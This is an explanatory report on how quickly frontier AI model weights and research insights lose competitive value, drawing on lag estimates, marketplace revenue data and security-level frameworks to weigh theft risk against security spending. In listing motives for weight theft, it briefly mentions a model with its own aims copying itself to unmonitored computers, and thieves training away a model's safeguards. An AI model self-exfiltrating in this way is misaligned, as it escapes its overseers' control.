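# How the Rapid Loss of Value of Frontier AI Models Affects Security Spending

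## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how does it lose value?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models at great expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Competitors, criminals and foreign governments have some reason to want these models without paying to develop them, so developers spend money on guarded data centres, vetted staff and software that detects intruders. How much security is worth buying depends partly on how long what it protects keeps its value, and a frontier model can lose most of its lead over rivals within months.

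A thief can take two quite different things from a developer: the finished model, or the knowledge of how to make one.

### The finished model

A finished model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, and their final values hold what it has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A frontier model's weights take up a few terabytes.

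RAND singles out the weights because they result from all the expensive parts of building a model, namely the chips, data and research. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights has to gather all of that again. A thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model.

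Computing power can still be a hurdle. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). But a spy agency that wants a model for its own staff needs far fewer chips than a company with customers to serve.

The file's size helps the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than one of a few pages. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the file itself, so a developer can give them access through software that resists copying. But a leak is permanent. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its day leaked, and cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

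Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, host and modify. Moonshot, for example, planned to release K3's weights within ten days of unveiling the model. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, but their release reduces the value of other developers' secret weights, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a free one is nearly as good.

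### The know-how

An algorithmic insight is a method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, includes in this category the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training of a model on people's judgements of its answers) and the many tricks that make a trained model cheaper to run. It excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

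Insights are hard to secure because they are often kept in many places. The same training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document, on a slide for executives and in the memories of a dozen researchers. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but even important ones can fit into a few sentences. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Employees can also steal insights deliberately. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

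A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, though a thief without them might sell it to someone better equipped. Someone who can use the insight can benefit from it repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary who had obtained the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before their publication. That adversary would have had no model to run, but could have used the techniques to improve every language model it trained from then on. A training recipe is therefore worth a great deal to a rival laboratory and very little to a criminal gang, while both could use a stolen model immediately.

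The two assets overlap somewhat, because a thief can learn some of the innovations behind a model from its weights. A rival can also extract part of a model's ability without stealing either asset, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival can collect those outputs by querying the stronger model as a customer would. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale, with systems that, according to CyberScoop, spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Even so, distillation limits what securing the weights can achieve, because a developer that sells access to its model exposes some of the model's ability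 with every answer.

A fast follower is a company that reaches a given capability soon after the leader, whether through its own research, copying or both. Outsiders often cannot tell how much came from each. Moonshot is a fast follower because of K3, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused it of large-scale distillation.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

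| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Scale of one operation | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | 1 person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | 1 person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access | Likely stops them |
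| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Likely stops most |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most |

The attack budgets rise a millionfold from top to bottom, while the assurance of protection weakens. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4 attacks a year, despite their cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same levels to insights, so a developer can protect its weights at one level and its insights at another.

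Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to choose a security level by weighing its own costs and benefits, and they do not try to quantify the loss from the theft of any particular insight. They do say that developers should consider an insight's shelf life, which is how long it gives its holder an advantage before something better supersedes it or someone else finds it independently.

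### Why steal weights at all?

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, by Dave Banerjee, lists reasons to steal a model's weights. Banerjee says the list was hastily written, and a commenter objected that its first two entries are really reasons not to steal them. The first is that a thief would make no money selling public access to the model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI on price. The second is that the thief would learn little about how to build the next model, since weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal research documents, which a thief might extract by questioning it, but the commenter doubted that current models have been trained on such documents. Banerjee adds that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's insights too.

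Banerjee lists several motives for stealing a model. A thief could train away its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. A thief could also sell it to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million. Access to an unreleased model might be worth even more if the model speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes its users' research five times as fast, which would let a lagging country catch up with the leaders or overtake them. Activists might publish the weights out of conviction, but a government would be very unlikely to, because admitting the theft would harm it diplomatically. Banerjee also includes the possibility that a model with aims of its own copies itself to computers nobody monitors.

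Banerjee is sceptical about the sale. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, buyers can get something comparable for free by waiting a little, and those who don't wait still face both of the limits at the top of the list. The $100 million is a guess, but the reasoning seems sound for any model already on the market. It applies less easily to the other motives. A state that steals an unreleased model to speed up its research gains the months that open-weight models have yet to make up. Someone planning a biological attack doesn't need the best model, just one good enough for the job.

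### How an asset loses value

In this kind of theft, the thief copies the asset and the owner keeps the original. The owner loses exclusivity, and with it some or all of the asset's competitive value, which is the value it has because rivals lack an equivalent. Competitive value also declines without theft.

An asset can lose value when its owner replaces it with a better one. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On 17 November, it released a successor that beat the older model on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

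A model may also lose value because a rival matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

An asset can also lose value by becoming cheap to reproduce. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026, he spent about $73 to train a model that scored slightly higher.

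Karpathy's figures amount to a roughly 2.5-fold fall each year, and better chips explain only part of such declines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, improved algorithms alone halved the computing language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. New insights therefore help reduce the value of old weights. Insights also lose value when a better technique replaces them or a rival finds them independently, and publication can end their exclusivity in a day.

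How much this matters depends on who the asset is valuable to. Commercial value is what the asset earns its owner, and it falls as soon as customers have an alternative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. They described the resulting fear that models would become a commodity and the leading developers' margins would collapse.

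Strategic value is what the asset would be worth to a rival company or state, which depends on what the rival already has. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, the old weights lost much of their value to OpenAI, but they were still better than anything a laboratory six months behind had. Strategic value can therefore outlast commercial value, and an unreleased model can have high strategic value before it has earned anything.

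Misuse harm is the damage a thief could do with a stolen model, regardless of the model's market value. It depends on what the model can do rather than how it ranks against other models, so it does not necessarily fall when a better model appears.

### Two proposals

If weights go stale in months, shifting a developer's security spending from weights toward research insights looks attractive. The argument is that a good training method can be reused in later models, so guarding it protects the developer's advantage for longer. This holds only if insights outlast weights, and only if guarding them is affordable when they are spread across many employees' laptops and memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the opposite split, SL4 for the weights and SL2 for the insights, as reasonable for some organisations that judge the weights to be the likelier target.

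The other proposal is to concentrate protection around a model's release, when its lead is greatest, and relax it as rivals catch up. The developer would need defences it can raise and lower within months. It would also need to raise them early enough. On Banerjee's account of what a research-minded thief wants, a model is most tempting before its release, while the developer is already using it internally.

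## How quickly do model weights lose their competitive value?

A frontier model's weights lose most of their competitive value within a year. Researchers measure the decline mainly by how long free models take to match the original or how quickly paying customers leave it. Customers leave before free models catch up because they can switch to a better paid model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

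The capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a given level of ability and the first follower matching it. Most researchers use open-weight models as the followers, because outsiders can test them freely and because a free model of equal ability reduces the leading model's exclusivity more than a paid one does.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the world's best models. Epoch combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

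Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag by four months looks short, given that OpenAI needed more than eight months to cover the same distance. One reason is that Epoch's test is lenient: it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for the period since January 2023, so the lag seems to have grown a little.

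Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) keeps some of its tests private. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. On a public test of software repairs, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have selected them after seeing where a Chinese model did badly.

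Estimates of how far a single model lags behind the frontier can differ threefold. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a widely used index of mostly public tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it most closely with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

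Measurements from the autumn fall mostly in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months in cyber skills. The shortest recent figure is Raschka's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest for that model, while Epoch's daily average also includes the following weeks, when the lag grows. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

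Four to eight months is a fair range for general ability. The upper half seems more believable because developers can't prepare for secret tests.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Most of these figures measure how long ago the abilities that anyone can now download first appeared. A developer deciding how to protect a new model would rather know how long it will be before somebody matches it. The two lengths of time are the same only while the lag stays steady.

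A common way to measure lags is to divide a benchmark into score thresholds, say every five percentage points. Each lag is the time from when a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights secret, first passes a threshold until an open-weight model passes it too. On CAISI's tests, a lag that began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 would have ended with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Those six months are both how long GPT-5.2's lead over open-weight models lasted, counting forward from December, and how far behind open-weight models were, counting back from June.

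Average lags are hard to measure for recent models because some of their leads have not ended. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's chart with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro had 337. Nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach 368. An average of forward-looking lags for recent models would be too short, because it would leave out such cases and include only the leads that ended quickly. Researchers can avoid this bias by recording each lag under the follower's release date, but they then describe only leads that are already over.

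Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks suited to each, and measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with the closed model that began each era. In the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and the current era includes a slower case, in which GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

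A shrinking catch-up time can be consistent with Epoch's finding that the lag has grown slightly. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match one older model, while Epoch measures how far followers are behind the current best model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the era before. Because releases are more frequent, a follower can match the model that opened the era sooner than before and still be just as far behind the newest one.

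### Models that outsiders have never tested

All of these comparisons use released models, and Epoch notes that the leading developers don't always release their best. A model also exists for some time before its release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use it as Fable.

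The follower may hold its model back too, so the adjustment is:

real lead = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the measured lag is four months, and the leader waits 114 days to release its model while the follower waits one month, the leader has its weights for nearly seven months before the follower has anything equal. The measured lag is right if both wait equally long. Cloutier and colleagues accept that American developers may spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai, but point out that long delays are nothing new. That is a fair defence of their trend over time, though the measured lag still understates the lead whenever the leader waits longer than the follower.

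The formula starts from a model's release date, but some models are never released. A developer that uses such a model internally may be further ahead than any public benchmark could show, and the model's weights are exposed to theft the whole time they are on its servers.

### How fast do customers leave?

The best evidence on customers comes from sales records on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models by changing one line of code.

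Zhang and colleagues tracked each model version's share of the marketplace's revenue starting in its fourth week on sale, because customers are still connecting a new version to their software before then. The median frontier version lost half of that starting share within the next twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty weeks. After a year, it had about 4% of the starting share left. Newer versions from rival developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share. The same developer's newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers swap one of its versions for another. Almost none of the loss came from price competition.

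The weights themselves don't change in that year, so the loss comes entirely from what else is on offer. Zhang and colleagues describe it with a model in which customers choose between versions by capability and price. A version's share then shrinks at the rate

λ = β × g

where β is how strongly customers respond to capability and g is how fast rivals' capability grows, with the most popular rivals counting most. The half-life is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ. If rivals improve twice as fast, the half-life of every existing model drops by half, whatever its owner does.

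β depends on the job. In programming, a frontier version's share had a half-life of nine weeks. In role-play, where people use a model as a fictional character, it was seven months, and in translation the share didn't decline at all. Presumably an older model already translates well enough that few customers look for a better one. The same weights can therefore be nearly worthless to a programming company and still useful to a translation service.

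A model version can lose market share and still earn nearly as much if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year had lost nearly all of its share but earned 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the AI industry's largest companies. If it had grown only as fast as they did, the same version's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

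Twelve weeks is probably too short an estimate for the whole market. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy through OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to switch more slowly when they have built and tested a system around one version. The researchers expect faster switching in developers' own chat apps, where the default model usually changes on the day of a release.

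Traffic also shifts quickly among open-weight models, even though none of them is exclusive. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models dominated the first months of its records, then lost ground within the year to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a newer DeepSeek model. According to *State of AI* (2026), two DeepSeek models handled more than half of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic in late 2024, but about a year later no single open-weight model had more than a quarter.

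Scientists keep using models much longer. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) traced 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers and counted the papers that used a model as a research tool. Use peaked after about four years for models released in 2019 and after 18 months for those released in 2023. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and finds that it shrinks by 23% with each later release year. The estimate leaves out models whose use is still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are. The result held when Trišović included only models that had reached a minimum age.

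Customers stay loyal partly for reasons unrelated to the weights. PitchBook's investment analysis *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. It forecasts that Anthropic's hold on its customers will last longer, because companies have built its programming tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software. Someone who copied the weights would not gain those customers.

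Investors' reactions to model releases add little evidence about how quickly weights lose value. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open-weight ones. The size of these changes did not depend on how close the model was to the frontier, and bond yields also reflect expectations about the whole economy. Share prices would be more relevant, and shares of American technology firms tied to AI may have done worse around open-weight releases, but Björkegren found those results too noisy to say so with much confidence.

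### Why a four-month lag is not a four-month half-life

The four-month lag is the time until an equally capable model becomes available. It is not a half-life, which describes a steady decline, so it is not a basis for writing off half of a model's value every four months.

If an open-weight model matches a new frontier model after four months, no other rival appears before then, and every customer immediately switches to the free model, the frontier model's owner earns its full income for four months and nothing afterwards. With a four-month half-life, the income starts falling on the first day and never quite reaches zero. The table shows the owner's monthly income as a percentage of its starting level in both cases, and with the twelve-week half-life from OpenRouter.

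| Months since the start | Match at four months, all customers leave | Four-month half-life | Twelve-week half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 59 | 47 |
| 6 | 0 | 35 | 22 |
| 12 | 0 | 13 | 5 |

Total income also differs between the two patterns. If income declines with a constant half-life, the total over the model's life is the starting monthly income times the half-life in months, divided by 0.69. With a four-month half-life, the model is therefore worth 5.8 months of its starting income. With a sudden loss after four months, it is worth four, so someone who mistook the lag for a half-life would overvalue the model by 44%.

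With a twelve-week half-life, total income also adds up to four months' worth, but it is spread over a longer period. After four months, the owner in the sudden-loss case has no more income to earn, so a thief would gain nothing of commercial value. With the twelve-week half-life, more than a third of the total income is still to come at that point.

Real models fit neither case. Their income starts falling before an equally good free model exists, because competing paid models come out first. They still earn some income after the free model is released, because some customers are slow to switch and some find that the free model does worse on their own work than on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

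The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60. Customers who needed only a score of 51 could switch at once, but those who pay for the best model available had no reason to, so Fable 5 kept almost all of its value to them.

### What does it cost to match a model?

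The price of a given ability falls quickly once several developers can supply it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running benchmarks on different models by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

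The price of the newest abilities fell fastest. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. At these rates, the price halves about every ten and a half weeks for the highest band, close to the pace at which frontier versions lose revenue share on OpenRouter, and in nearly 16 months for the lowest. These prices limit what a thief could earn by selling access to a stolen model and what a government would save by running one itself instead of paying for a legal equivalent. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length. A thief who wants to use the latest model heavily therefore needs more and more computing power.

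Competition and cheaper chips explain some of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open-weight models, which many companies can host and which therefore sell at close to cost, and by dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They found a remaining improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

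That estimate is about running models, but a rival that wants to match a frontier model has to train one. For training, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving time of eight months, which equals a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The data behind that figure end in 2023, so it may not describe current methods well. But the two figures are close, so threefold a year is a reasonable assumption for an example.

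Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run. If the price of computing stays the same, the cost of matching the result after t months is $1 billion × 3^(−t/12):

| Months later | Cost of matching the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 6 | $577 million |
| 12 | $333 million |
| 24 | $111 million |

The cost of matching a model falls about threefold a year, halving roughly every seven and a half months. It would still fall quickly at a somewhat slower pace. At the 2.5-fold yearly fall in Karpathy's GPT-2 example, matching a $1 billion model would cost $400 million after one year and $160 million after two. Cheaper chips would reduce costs below what the threefold rate implies.

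The example leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the price of data. It also assumes that the follower knows the better algorithms. If the leading developers keep those secret, an outsider has to discover them or use older, more expensive methods, so its cost of matching a model falls more slowly than the industry's. Stolen insights would help reduce that difference.

For a rival with the chips and skill to train its own model, stealing weights saves time and roughly what it would then cost to train an equal model. A theft on the day training ends saves the full $1 billion, and a theft a year later saves a third of that. The saving can disappear much earlier if an equally capable open-weight model is released. Four months after the training run, training an equal model would still cost about $690 million, but if such an open-weight model came out that month, the rival could download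 it instead.

### Retirement dates and account books

Developers keep selling a model long after it has lost most of its competitive value. Zhang and colleagues found that developers announce a version's retirement after a median of eleven months, when its revenue share is one-fortieth of its peak, and stop serving it after sixteen. Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), websites that track models report a drop from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and four other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and Anthropic retired all of its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, giving customers 60 to 114 days' notice.

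The weights have to stay on servers that answer customers' requests until the model is shut down. A developer that set its security budget as if the weights kept their full value until then would overstate the commercial loss from a theft near the end many times over.

The accounting lifetimes of ordinary software and servers are longer still. US government statisticians write off software over three to five years, or 33% to 55% of its value a year, and the large technology companies write off their AI servers over five or six years. By comparison, a frontier version on OpenRouter loses 96% of its revenue share in a year. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, after subtracting this loss, only a seventh to a quarter of developers' investment in versions adds to the value of the versions they hold.

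Some of what a developer pays for carries over from one version of a model to later ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses 39% to 50% of its value a year, which gives it a half-life of 12 to 17 months, at least four times as long as the version's. That capability presumably includes staff, data and working software as well as insights, so the estimate doesn't measure how quickly insights alone lose value. No developer discloses how its spending divides between the version and the capability that carries over.

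## How long do research insights stay valuable?

The capability that carries over from one model version to the next has a half-life of 12 to 17 months, but that figure covers staff, data and software as well as research insights. It is harder to measure how long insights alone stay valuable, because customers don't visibly abandon a training method as they do a model, and a rival that finds the same method rarely announces it. The evidence comes from a few well-dated cases, experiments on which methods matter most, and studies of secrets in older industries.

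### Superseded or rediscovered

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that an insight's shelf life can be anything from weeks to years, but they put no figures on particular insights.

The risks of supersession and rediscovery add up. Suppose that better methods supersede an insight at a rate s per year and that rivals find it at a rate r. If both rates are constant, the chance that the insight still gives an exclusive advantage after t years is

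e^(−(s + r)t)

The insight's half-life is then about 0.69 / (s + r), shorter than under either risk alone. If an insight would have a half-life of three years from supersession alone and one year from rediscovery alone, its combined half-life is nine months. If rivals usually find an insight within three months, its half-life hardly depends on whether it would have stayed the best method for three years or ten.

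Rediscovery also comes sooner when more laboratories are looking. If five laboratories would each need four years on average, the first of them should succeed after about ten months. The original holder would still be ahead of the other four, so it would lose its advantage gradually unless somebody published the insight.

### One insight, many models

An insight can be worth more than any single model because its holder can reuse it. Suppose an insight halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and its holder trains three successive models for $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion. A rival without the insight would have to spend twice as much to match each one. Stealing the insight would save the rival $1 billion on the first model, $3 billion over two and $7 billion over all three. Stealing the first model's weights would save the rival $2 billion, but it would have to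 start again with the next model.

In this example, the insight becomes more valuable than the weights only at the second model. If the rival would have found the insight by itself before then, the weights were more valuable to steal.

The savings also scale with the thief's budget, so a laboratory with a hundredth of the budget saves a hundredth as much. DeepSeek is a common example of clever methods making up for scarce chips, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model covers only computing for the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

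The value of a stolen insight also depends on when the thief gets it, as the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. Researchers published the core technique in June 2017, the same month Google researchers published the transformer. A thief who had obtained it a few months earlier would have had no large language model to use it on. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, which used human feedback to make a language model follow instructions, appeared in March 2022. Learning early how well the technique worked would have been most valuable shortly before then, to a developer that already had large models but didn't yet know how much it could improve them.

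### An idea that everyone could see

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. OpenAI's lead on those benchmarks had lasted 4.3 months, about half the 8.5 months that Cloutier and colleagues found on the tests they used.

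The release of o1-preview probably helped DeepSeek, because every competitor then knew that longer reasoning worked and roughly how well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

DeepSeek took 4.3 months to release an equal product, but it must have had a workable method earlier, because it still had to train the model. It may also have had help, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its success partly to distillation from reasoning models. R1's scores don't show that DeepSeek found the same method as OpenAI, and OpenAI may have kept some of its methods exclusive for longer. DeepSeek published a paper on R1's training within days of the release, so other developers no longer had to work out a method for themselves.

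### Methods that leave no trace

Some training methods leave no sign in a model's behaviour, so rivals have nothing to imitate and no proof that the methods exist. These methods are hard to study because the companies that know about them have strong reasons to keep them secret.

In one case, a secret research insight could have stayed valuable for up to 26 months. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, but it favoured larger models too strongly. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published a correction, under which model size and data grow in equal proportion. It is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it. A laboratory that had known the correct rule in January 2020 could have kept an advantage until the correction was published. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction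 reduces the computing needed about 3.7-fold at the scale of notable training runs in 2023. They caution that nobody knows how many developers had followed the old rule. Some may have corrected it privately, which would have shortened the advantage.

The transformer has lasted much longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024. Both models use the transformer, a 2015 method of splitting text into tokens, and AdamW, a procedure from November 2017 for adjusting a model's weights during training. Based on the catalogue's dates, ten of the 36 were more than five years old by the end of 2024, and the median age was about two and a half years.

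Those ages show that good methods can stay useful through many generations of models. They are a poor guide to how long a typical insight lasts, because Barnett listed only methods that developers were still using. All 36 were also public. Google, for example, gave up exclusive use of the transformer when it published the design on 12 June 2017, so the years since then measure only how long the design has gone without being replaced.

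No one knows how long Google could have kept the transformer to itself, but rivals would not have needed much equipment to find it. The original experiments ran on one machine with eight processors. Barnett estimates that about half of the catalogued innovations needed no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and university researchers produced seven of the 36. The computing estimates cover only reported experiments, so they leave out failed attempts, whose cost a thief would also avoid. Rediscovery may also be getting more expensive. Barnett found that the computing used to develop each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none.

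### Which insights matter most?

Most insights are worth little individually. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without certain innovations and compared how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the innovations cut the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the individual gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Someone who steals ten innovations therefore probably gains much less than the individual gains would imply, especially if the stolen innovations overlap with ones the thief already has.

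The transformer was the major exception. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Counting each doubling of efficiency equally, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together.

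Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the extrapolation for extending results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of computing, and notes that the experiments didn't test better data or later stages of training. The exact percentage therefore deserves little trust. But the pattern has some independent support. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) also found that the most important advances tended to depend on large amounts of computing. In their own small model, those advances did nothing or made performance slightly worse.

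Whether a method's benefit depends on scale affects who can rediscover it. A small laboratory that tests a scale-dependent method may see no benefit and drop it. A large one can afford to test it at the scale where it works, and would also gain the most from stealing it. Secrecy therefore lasts longest against the competitors who could do the least with the insight. Such an insight isn't easy to recognise just because the first experiments are cheap, like those in Barnett's catalogue.

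Because the value of some insights depends on scale, rapid progress in AI software is also weaker evidence than it seems that insights lose their value quickly. Epoch AI's article gives a rough guess that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. If that progress came from new methods replacing old ones, few insights would last long. But part of it may come from developers using an old insight, such as the transformer, at ever larger scale, which makes that insight more valuable. In that case, the main threat to the value of most insights is a rare change of design, such as the move away from LSTMs, after which whatever a laboratory privately knew about tuning them in 2017 was worth little within a few years.

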